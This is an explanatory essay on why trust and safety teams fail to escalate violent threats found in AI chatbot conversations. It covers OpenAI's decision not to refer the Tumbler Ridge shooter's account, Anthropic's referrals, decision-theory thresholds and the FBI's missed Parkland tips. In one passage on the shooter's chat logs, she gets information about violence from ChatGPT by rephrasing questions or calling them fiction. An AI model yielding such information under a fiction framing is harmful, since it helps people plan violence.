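# Why trust and safety review teams fail to escalate, and how to design against it

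## How flagged conversations are reviewed, and what counts as a missed escalation

Trust and safety teams at internet companies find harmful uses of their products and act on them. At companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), part of that work concerns users who may be about to hurt somebody. Software scans conversations and flags conversations or accounts for human reviewers, who can dismiss the case, ban the user, pass the case on or tell the police.

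Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority, inside or outside the company. A referral is an escalation to someone outside the company, usually the police. A team under-escalates when it passes on fewer serious cases than the company's stated standard, or a defensible one, would require. Outsiders cannot measure how often this happens because the companies publish very little about their decisions. Most of what researchers know about failures to escalate comes from hospital wards, banks, a police tip line and laboratory experiments, and it only partly applies to chatbots.

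### One conversation, from flag to referral

In October 2025, the public description of OpenAI's process was short. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, software flagged conversations in which someone was planning to harm others, and a human reviewer could report the person to the police if the threat looked imminent. OpenAI published a longer account, *Our commitment to community safety*, in April 2026.

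A case from the following month illustrates the whole review process. A 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida spent about two months writing to ChatGPT about his girlfriend, who had left him in March. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the *Palm Beach Post* and the arrest warrant, he wrote first about the breakup and then about a plan. He would wait with flowers in the parking lot of her gym, and if she refused to take him back, he would shoot her and then himself.

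Automated tools flag conversations first. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Users can also report violations, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, but a private chat rarely has a second reader who could do so. In the Florida case, the software flagged the messages. If it had missed them, reviewers would probably never have seen them.

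Trained staff then read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They need this context because a thriller writer and a stalker can type the same sentence. They decide that the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence, that the case needs closer review, or that they can dismiss it or put it at the back of the queue as low risk.

If a user commits an offense that carries a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. In October 2026 OpenAI also announced milder steps. ChatGPT will be able to end chats when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI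 To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

A ban protects the service but does nothing for the woman at the gym, and the company may lose its only view of the man. *Law Enforcement Referral*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), says that warnings, removals and bans supplement a referral and never replace one that the case calls for.

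The small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm goes to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which they can do even if the user hasn't specified a target, a means and a time. The Florida man's case was easy because he had specified all three. OpenAI reported him, and the FBI passed the logs to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on *USA Today*'s reporting.

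A serious case can stop at any of these handovers, and the losses compound. If detection, first review and investigation each pass on nine in ten real threats, only 73 percent reach the police. The April account does not list the structured criteria, identify the person or role that makes the final decision, or explain what a reviewer can do if they think a colleague has closed a case wrongly.

### What Anthropic and the trade body publish

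Anthropic gives this work to its Safeguards team. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) says the team includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Anthropic usually requires legal process before it shares user information, but its public policy makes an exception for emergencies. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the policy, which allows Anthropic to share the information if it believes there is an emergency "that may result in imminent physical harm or death" and that sharing without delay may avert it.

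Two cases show how the rule is applied. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reconstructs both from press reports. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, human reviewers read them, Anthropic reported them, and deputies arrested her by the end of that month. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

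Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies specify what the company may do, but not who does it, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below that threshold. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. His criticism of the policies seems right, and the last omission is the most serious for anyone studying under-escalation.

American law leaves most of this to the companies. A federal statute requires them to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, or face fines. For many other harms, TSPA notes, no law requires a report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the clearinghouse for the first half of 2026. For violence, the company has disclosed "over 200" police referrals in the third quarter. The legal duty cannot explain the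 whole gap, since software can match a known image to a list and no list exists for threats. But without such a duty, a violence referral happens only when someone at the company chooses to make it.

TSPA recommends making that choice with vetted criteria and training rather than intuition or "group think". The factors it lists are the credibility, proximity, actionability and specificity of the threat, and the potential for public attention. Public attention concerns the company's reputation at least as much as anyone's safety.

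### Four outcomes and a threshold

A referral is correct if the person posed a serious danger and false if they did not. If the team does not refer someone who posed a serious danger, that is a missed case, even if the team banned the account. Not referring someone who posed no serious danger is a correct dismissal.

Reviewers do not know at the time which of the four they are choosing. At best they have a probability, and they need a threshold: the level of assessed risk above which a case must go up or out. Decision theory supplies one. Call the probability of serious harm *p*, the cost of a false referral C_F and the cost of a miss C_M. A referral does damage only if the person was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. Staying silent does damage only if the person was dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × C_M. Referring is the better choice when the second figure is larger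 than the first, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false referral. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

No measurement can settle that ratio, because setting it means weighing deaths against the loss of privacy and armed officers at the door of somebody who was venting. Huxiu raises a less obvious harm: users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would hide the people who most need help. One referral shows how serious the harm could be. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days after a tip from OpenAI. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators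 received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

The formula also assumes that a referral prevents the harm. If the police would stop only half of the attacks they hear about, a referral does half as much good, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Even so, a reviewer who reads "imminent and credible" is unlikely to think of one chance in fifty. Perhaps the companies give false referrals much more weight than the 99 to 1 ratio implies, which would be a respectable position if they stated it, or perhaps nobody has done the calculation. A likely attack six months away may also fail the standard because it isn't "imminent".

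The threshold for asking a colleague should be far lower than the one for calling the police, because a needless internal escalation takes some staff time but doesn't put anyone's liberty at risk. If both steps used the same standard, too many cases would never get past the first reviewer.

### Ten real threats among ten thousand accounts

Low thresholds produce many false referrals because the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the software flags, is low. In a hypothetical example, a company flags 10,000 accounts, ten of which belong to people who pose a real threat. If a reviewer catches 70 percent of the real threats and wrongly refers 2 percent of the other accounts, the result is seven correct referrals and about 200 false ones.

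| | Real threat | No serious danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 7 correct referrals | about 200 false referrals | about 207 |
| Not referred | 3 missed cases | about 9,790 correct dismissals | about 9,793 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

So a reviewer who is right about 98 percent of harmless people still makes about 29 false referrals for each correct one. By the formula, the referrals as a whole are worth sending if a miss is more than 29 times as bad as a false alarm, even though a police officer who receives them might reasonably consider them a bad source of tips.

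More referrals are not always better. If the company tells its reviewer to be bolder, she might now catch nine of the ten threats but wrongly refer 5 percent of the other conversations. She would catch two more threats but make about 300 more false referrals, or 150 for each extra threat. If missing a threat is as bad as making 99 false referrals, the change is not worth making, even though her referrals still look worthwhile on average.

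OpenAI's figure of "over 200" referrals in a quarter is close to the total in the table only by coincidence. Rijo points out that the company didn't give an earlier quarter for comparison, the number of users or conversations behind the figure, or the number of arrests or charges. Without that information, 200 referrals could be far too many or far too few.

### Who hears about the mistakes

Companies hear about wrongful bans and false referrals far more often than about missed escalations. Users who are wrongly banned can appeal. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records about 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, of which the company upheld about 1,000. A false referral can lead to customer complaints, legal action and press coverage. Nobody appeals a dismissal, because the user has no reason to and the person in danger usually doesn't know the conversation exists. According to Huxiu,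 the Florida analyst told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend did not yet know of his threats. A missed case is discovered only if the user attacks someone, investigators find the chat, and somebody traces it back to an old flag.

The rarity of real cases makes this worse. If fifty reviewers split the 10,000 accounts evenly, each reviews 200 and makes four false referrals on average, while at most three of the fifty miss anyone. Even if reviewers learned the outcome of every case, nearly all of them would conclude from experience that their mistake is referring too much.

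Missed escalations rarely come to light, but one that does may involve deaths and can frighten a company into referring far more conversations. The company is then reacting to a single case, from which it learns little about the others. Some false referrals also stay hidden, because officers visit, find nothing and never call back. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but, as Rijo observes, has not committed to particular metrics. Referral counts alone would not fill in the bottom row of the table, which requires an audit of the dismissed cases.

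### Three reasons a serious case goes nowhere

The three missed cases in the table could have had different causes. In one, the reviewer put the risk at 5 percent, and company policy required a higher estimate for escalation. She followed the rule and the threshold worked as intended, so any objection should go to the people who set it. In another, the reviewer mistook a real plan for fiction and put the risk near zero. Better training, more context or a second reader might help prevent that error of judgment. In the last, the reviewer thought the case was serious, but either she did not raise it or the person she told did not act.

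All three look the same from outside because each involves a flag, perhaps a ban, and no call to the police. Telling them apart requires a record of what each reviewer believed at the time, which is why OpenAI's 2025 decision not to refer an account from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is hard to classify. A miss can also happen without a mistake. If the threshold for referral is a 1 percent chance that someone is dangerous, a team that correctly rates 1,000 people at half a percent each should refer none of them, but should expect about five to be dangerous.

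Changing the threshold does little when a reviewer has a concern but never passes it on. One of researchers' two main explanations for this silence is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. In a review team, the first reader might ban an account and assume that the investigators will consider contacting the police, while the investigators assume that the first reader would have marked anything urgent.

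Organizational silence is a shared habit of withholding concerns because raising them seems risky or useless. A reviewer who has watched managers turn down several similar cases may close the next one herself, though she still believes the user means what he wrote.

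## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to her former school, killed five students and an educational assistant, injured around two dozen people and shot herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent conversations. Some employees had wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided not to.

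The Tumbler Ridge case is the best-documented missed referral at an AI company so far. Nearly all of the documentation comes from OpenAI, people suing it, and insiders who talked to the *Wall Street Journal*, so much of it is disputed.

### The decision in June 2025

Over several days that month, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police, as OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI found a violation and closed the account.

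About a dozen employees discussed whether to refer the user to the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes The Wall Street Journal's first report on the case. Some saw signs of real violence to come and urged senior managers to contact the police in Canada. Managers and lawyers decided against it because they took the messages for fantasy and were concerned about the user's privacy. Those reasons come from 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that the activity did not meet its standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

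Fantasy and privacy are very different reasons for not calling the police. Dismissing the messages as fantasy means judging that harm was unlikely. Privacy doesn't affect that likelihood, but it makes a false referral more harmful, which raises the threshold for making one. Managers have no obvious advantage over investigators in telling a fantasy from a plan. They do have a good claim to decide how much a wrongful police visit should count, but they ought to decide it in advance and for every account. If they decide it afresh each time, while looking at one user's messages, nobody can tell whether they are applying a policy or following a hunch.

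It would also help to know how many of the dozen wanted to call the police, since the public accounts give the number only as "some". If it was two, the managers sided with the majority, but if it was ten, they overrode nearly everyone who had looked at the case.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar was back on ChatGPT two days after the ban. According to 凤凰网, she used another existing account, while OpenAI has said that she created a new one. The difference matters because a company can look for a user's existing accounts on the day of the ban, but it can catch a new one only by recognizing the same person later. She went on having similar conversations for months, and OpenAI found the second account only after the shooting, once her name was public.

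The ban did not keep her off the service, and it left her second account unconnected to her history on the first. If the software had flagged the second account, a reviewer would have seen a clean record and no sign that a dozen people had recently argued about calling the police on her.

OpenAI may have had another chance to catch the case. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that "several months ago" the company had brought in mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts to help refine its criteria for referrals. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the revised rules if it discovered the account today. If those rules were already in force before February 10, OpenAI had a closed case that met its current standard and had not reopened it. O'Leary did not mention any review of old cases. Such a review need not take much work, because a company that loosens its criteria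 could start with the accounts its employees had argued over. OpenAI probably did not have many that a dozen employees had debated.

### The letter and the apology

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. He said afterwards that he was disappointed that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and the justice minister warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change. The exchange appears in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), an opinion piece by a Canadian law professor who opposes a reporting duty.

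O'Leary wrote to Solomon within days. She maintained that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, and said the referral criteria now allow for users who never discuss a target, a means and a time. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. It also promised to get better at recognizing banned users who return and to periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

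In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web, 2026).

### The lawsuits

In April 2026, families of seven people whom Van Rootselaar killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They accuse the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks into serious misuse, concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

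On September 2, thirty more people, all students and staff who had been at the school, filed suits in the same court (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). They added the allegation that the global affairs team had rejected the recommendation. That team handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist who is not a defendant. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a seventh-grade teacher's complaint, which alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. She makes the allegation "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand.

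Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. He also denied that political or public relations factors had influenced the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department both report to him and work together on the standards for referrals.

Kwon's denial is specific, and the plaintiffs have not yet published evidence that contradicts it, but it covers only one executive and one motive. OpenAI has not publicly named the person who made the final decision in June 2025 or said whether that person accepted the investigators' advice.

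British Columbia then sued OpenAI as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the province bases this claim on the insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The complaint therefore does not independently confirm the Journal's evidence. The province wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs.

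OpenAI argues that it has no legal responsibility for the shooter's crimes. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Eby says the company had earlier walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The suits were still pending in December. OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs may show what the reviewers saw, but only the company's internal messages would show who overruled whom.

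### Why nobody called the police

Employees saw a danger and raised it with senior managers, so silence does not explain the decision. Training employees to speak up would not have changed it.

Investigators who lose an argument like this one may stay silent about the next case, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened at OpenAI. In October 2026 three fired employees said that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, and OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The firings came to light more than a year after the Tumbler Ridge decision and are weak evidence of how the investigators felt in June 2025. OpenAI also had an anonymous line for staff by then, described in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, but the procedure there is for possible violations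 of law or policy, and a manager who decides that a case falls below the threshold has arguably violated neither.

Diffusion of responsibility is harder to rule out. With a dozen people in the discussion, each could have left the matter to the others, but those who wanted to call the police pressed their seniors to act. Diffusion is more plausible among the managers and lawyers, since a manager can see the refusal as legal advice while a lawyer sees it as a business decision. The ban may have made this easier by making everyone feel that the company had acted. All of this is conjecture. The one relevant fact is that eighteen months later OpenAI has said who did not make the decision but not who did, though it may know internally.

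Overwork is another possible explanation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Peyerl (2026), a manager on the investigations team, also calls the team tiny in the talk *Building the Future of AI*. It includes former police officers, psychologists, engineers and analysts. A shortage of people might help explain why nobody noticed the second account. But about a dozen employees looked at the first account, so lack of time is a poor explanation for how they handled it.

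OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for referral because reviewers looked for a credible and imminent plan and did not find one. The company later relaxed its criteria and says the same account would now qualify. That fits a rule under which vague but frightening conversations could not lead to a referral. It also fits the timing of the attack, which came eight months after the ban. OpenAI could have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025 and still have missed a dangerous person.

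The strict threshold did not decide the case by itself. Investigators who worked under the same standard wanted to call the police. Words like "credible" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them, and "imminent" could mean tonight or this year. A strict threshold is also a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than managers overruling their own experts, because a company can announce a new threshold and move on.

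The habit of demanding certainty may also outlast a change in the criteria. In his talk, given after the new criteria came in, Peyerl said before going to law enforcement "you need to be sure that this case is right". He was explaining why a human should check such cases, and he may only have meant that investigators should get the facts right. But a reviewer who has to be sure that someone is dangerous will refer almost nobody. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false referral, she should refer any user who she thinks has more than a 1% chance of hurting someone.

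The remaining issue is who had authority over referrals. According to the Journal, the people who had assessed the case could recommend a referral, but someone above them could refuse it. There are decent arguments for this arrangement. Investigators spend their time on the worst messages the software finds, which could make them overestimate danger, and a senior person can apply the same standard across investigators.

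But the check may have worked in only one direction. Nothing public suggests that managers also reviewed the cases investigators wanted to drop. If they didn't, the extra layer could only remove referrals, and any real threats that managers turned down would have added to those investigators had already missed.

The threshold and the veto together explain the decision better than silence or diffusion of responsibility does, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. That depends on what people believed at the time. If, for example, the investigators and managers all put the risk at about 5 percent but disagreed about whether that was enough to act on, a clear written threshold would have settled the argument. If the investigators put the risk at 10 percent and the managers at 0.1 percent, they disagreed about the facts, and the company let the people further from the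 evidence decide. A clearer threshold would not have helped much in that case.

### Reading the chats after the shooting

The Journal analyzed more than 28,000 exchanges from both accounts, going back to August 2023. According to ifeng (凤凰网), Van Rootselaar imagined mass shootings in at least 39 conversations. She also discussed suicide and weapons, and mentioned some details that later turned up in the attack. ChatGPT tried to discourage her in more than 2,000 messages and repeatedly suggested doctors or emergency services. At other times, she rephrased a question or called it fiction and got information about violence anyway.

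The reviewers in June 2025 cannot have seen all of this, because she had not yet written some of it and she continued on an account that OpenAI did not connect with her. A reader who knows about the shooting will also notice the lines that point towards it and pass over thousands that don't. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know that it happened. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same problem, because by February 2026 its staff knew what she had gone on to do.

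The OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 did not know an attack would follow, so their alarm is the best evidence that the danger was visible at the time. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how often the same employees had been alarmed about someone who turned out to be harmless. Suppose they urged a call on fifty accounts that year and one of the fifty users attacked somebody, making their warnings right 2 percent of the time. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false referral, a call is justified when the chance of an attack is above 1 percent, so all fifty calls were worth making. A manager who considered a miss only twenty times as bad would require a chance of nearly 5 percent and would turn down all fifty, including the call about the attacker.

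The police knew nothing about Van Rootselaar's chats, but they already had context for a referral. Local police had made repeated mental health visits to her address, the RCMP said, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. OpenAI presumably did not know about the police visits.

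This strengthens the case for a referral in one respect, because officers who already knew the household could have judged the messages better than a reviewer in San Francisco who had only the text. A company in that position only has to decide whether its information is worth adding to whatever the police may have, which is a lower standard than determining whether the user is dangerous.

But the police visits had not prevented the attack, and one more report might not have either. The less likely a report was to stop the attack, the weaker the case for sending it. The plaintiffs and the province say a warning could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, and the decision has to be judged by what a report was likely to achieve. That is still unclear because little is public about what the local police would have done with one.

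### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, a rate of more than 800 a year. The looser criteria have probably pushed the number up, but OpenAI gave no earlier figure. In its announcement, the company said that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo points out, it supported this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer whose lawyer says he is innocent and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI didn't disclose which countries or agencies received the other referrals, or how many concerned a threat against a particular person.

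The company may also have become much better at recognizing dangerous users, but a higher count alone would not be evidence of that, because lowering the threshold also raises the count. Suppose reviewers score each of the 10,000 flagged accounts in the earlier example, which include ten real threats, by how worrying it looks. Harmless users score 0 on average and dangerous users score 2. The scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. Reviewers refer everyone who scores above 3.

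| | Real threats referred | Harmless users referred | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original practice: refer above 3 | 1.6 | 13 | about 15 |
| Lower threshold: refer above 2 | 5 | 227 | about 232 |
| Better judgment: dangerous users average 3, refer above 3 | 5 | 13 | about 18 |

When the company lowers the threshold to 2, referrals rise fifteenfold, but the reviewers are no better at telling the two groups apart. They catch about three more threats and make 63 additional false referrals for each extra threat caught. That could still be the right choice for a company whose threshold was too high, and Tumbler Ridge gives good reason to think OpenAI's was.

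If reviewers instead get better at recognizing dangerous users, so that those users average 3 rather than 2, the company catches the same five threats with hardly any more referrals. Anyone who judges OpenAI by its number of referrals would therefore credit the other improvement and miss this one.

The count could also rise for reasons that have little to do with reviewers. ChatGPT may have more users, or the software may flag more of them. O'Leary promised in February to reassess the automated systems' thresholds, and any change to those would alter what reviewers see. OpenAI also faces dozens of lawsuits over a referral it didn't make, which gives it an obvious motive to make more referrals, whether or not they are warranted. To help outsiders tell these explanations apart, the community safety report that OpenAI plans for early 2027 would at least have to include the outcomes of referrals.

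### Whether the law should require a report

Geist wrote his opinion piece three weeks after the shooting. He understands why people want to hold someone responsible, but he argues that if companies are liable for not reporting what users write in private, they will watch users more closely and everyone will lose privacy. He would rather have companies disclose more about what they do.

The incentives support his worry. A legal duty makes missed cases worse for the company, while a false referral still mostly harms the user who finds the police at the door. The safest response for the company is to refer anyone who might conceivably be dangerous. The trigger for the duty also matters. Companies that have to report only the threats they know about have a reason to look less carefully, and requiring them to look for threats as well gives them a reason to read everything. Neither problem rules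 out a carefully limited duty, but a legislator who drafts one has to accept one of the problems or find a way around both.

Transparency also has limits. If OpenAI had published its criteria, people might have learned before the shooting that it expected users to spell out their plans, and somebody might have objected. The public would have learned nothing about this account from yearly totals. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He objects that the only people who look at the safety systems are the people who make money from them. That would still be true if they published more about their work.

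NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes something between these positions. AI companies would have to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on escalating possible violence. Humans would review cases and refer threats that are credible, specific and imminent. Companies would keep discretion over conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and could refer users in distress to 988, the American crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor, but the law would hold them accountable for carrying out their policies in good faith.

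This answers much of Geist's objection, since it does not reward a company for reading everything. But it probably would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. By OpenAI's account, the chats showed no imminent plan, and a requirement that threats also be specific is narrower than the criteria the company uses now. The account would probably have been left to the company's discretion, and OpenAI had already decided not to call. The proposal's duty to disclose and follow a policy is more useful for a case like this, because it would at least have given the investigators a public text to hold their managers to.

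Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such protocols could range from showing a helpline number on the screen to calling the police. The founder of a Canadian AI safety group told the news agency that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province had wanted.

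The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on how it might affect constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages. A company that chooses to pass on a conversation is in a different position from one that the state compels to do so, and the more closely a law specifies what companies must hand over, the more it will have to satisfy that protection.

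Much of the pressure in the United States has come through the courts. Before the September filings, Bond counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general is criminally investigating the company over a shooting at Florida State University. British Columbia has asked the federal court in San Francisco for money and for an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The order would apply only to OpenAI.

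## The FBI tip line and the warnings before the Parkland shooting

On February 14, 2018, Nikolas Cruz, a 19-year-old former student, killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him in the previous five months and had closed both. Within weeks of the shooting, Congress questioned the FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, about the warnings, so the public knows far more about who did what at the FBI than about OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account.

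Both warnings came in through the Public Access Line, a call center in West Virginia that takes tips for all 56 FBI field offices. David Bowdich told the Senate that it handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 electronic tips in 2017, with a staff of more than 160 (*Statement of David Bowdich*, 2018). Six days after his Senate testimony, he told a House hearing that about 2 percent of tips became leads for a field office before the shooting (House Judiciary Committee, *Preventable Violence in America*, 2018). That is roughly 30,000 leads from 1.5 million tips. A former FBI assistant director who once oversaw the operation told KVUE that choosing which tips to refer can be largely "subjective".

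The staff had little time to decide what to do with each tip. If 160 people worked 235 days a year and did nothing but take tips, each would handle about 40 a day, which leaves 12 minutes per tip for the call, the database search and the write-up. Nuisance calls take less time, but the call about Cruz lasted more than 13 minutes, before the operator had looked anything up.

### A comment on YouTube

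On September 25, 2017, a man in Mississippi reported a comment on one of his YouTube videos. A user called "nikolas cruz" had written that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". Tip line staff opened a lead in Guardian, the system the FBI uses to track possible terrorist threats, and assigned it to the field office in Jackson. An agent and a local officer interviewed the man a week later and got a screenshot. The agent searched FBI databases and public sources, concluded that nobody could tell who had written the comment, and closed the lead on October 11.

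The agent did not ask YouTube for the original post or tell the company to preserve it, according to CNN (2018). MPR News' *Caller told FBI Florida shooting suspect 'going to explode'* (2018) reports that Google, which owns YouTube, later told congressional staff it could have helped if the FBI had asked. CNN's sources also said that a second reviewer agreed to the closure because the comment did not look like a national security threat.

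The FBI closed the lead because it could not identify the writer and did not see a matter of national security, but neither reason meant that he was harmless. The agent did have only one sentence from a stranger whose username might have been false, and many people write such things as a joke.

### The call on January 5

On January 5, 2018, a close friend of the Cruz family, who had already called the police in Parkland, phoned the FBI tip line. According to a transcript that the Associated Press obtained, she said that Cruz had once held his mother at rifle-point, had killed animals, and had written online that he wanted to kill people. She named Instagram accounts where he had posted pictures of rifles and ammunition, apparently bought with his late mother's life insurance. She was afraid that he would go into a school and open fire.

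The caller left the decision to the FBI. BuzzFeed News' *Tipster Warned FBI About Florida School Shooting Suspect* quotes her as saying, "If they think it's something worth going into, fine." If not, she said, she would at least have a clear conscience.

The operator did not ask the standard investigative questions, according to a congressional summary of an FBI briefing in BuzzFeed News' *The FBI Says It Mishandled Multiple Tips About Nikolas Cruz*. She may not have had them in front of her. A congressman who asked about this at the briefing told McClatchy that call-takers had no script or outline (*FBI says big changes needed for tip line after Parkland shooting*, 2018).

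After the call, she searched the FBI's databases and found the closed Mississippi lead under the same name. Cruz had never been arrested, so the search turned up no criminal record.

She then consulted her supervisor, a special agent. She presumably didn't do this for every call, so this one probably struck her as serious. He didn't listen to the recording and, based on her account, told her to close the case as having "no lead value".

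Neither the operator nor the supervisor documented their conversation, and they later remembered it differently. The FBI could not establish how the operator had described the call, or whether she had mentioned the YouTube comment. As partial explanations, Bowdich told the House that the operator had focused on the caller not specifying a school, date or time, and that the supervisor may have thought the police in Parkland were already dealing with the matter because the caller had phoned them.

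Nobody at the FBI checked whether the police were already acting. The Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report* (2019) found that the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which polices Parkland, had mishandled its own information about Cruz in November 2017 and later disciplined a deputy for it. If Bowdich is right about the supervisor, this is diffusion of responsibility across agencies, because the supervisor saw less need to act when he thought the police already were.

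The FBI did not pass the call on to its Miami field office, the local police or the school. New Hampshire Public Radio's *FBI Received A Tip Last Month About Florida Shooting Suspect* (2018) reports that, under the bureau's protocols, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to Miami. The FBI therefore failed to meet its own standard, whereas OpenAI maintains that the Tumbler Ridge account fell short of the standard it had at the time.

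### Bad judgment or a bad procedure

John Rutherford, a member of the House committee, thought the tip line had a personnel problem. He could not imagine a policy that didn't require an investigation after a call like that, and the protocol did require one. Bowdich replied that the FBI was changing its procedures as well as its training.

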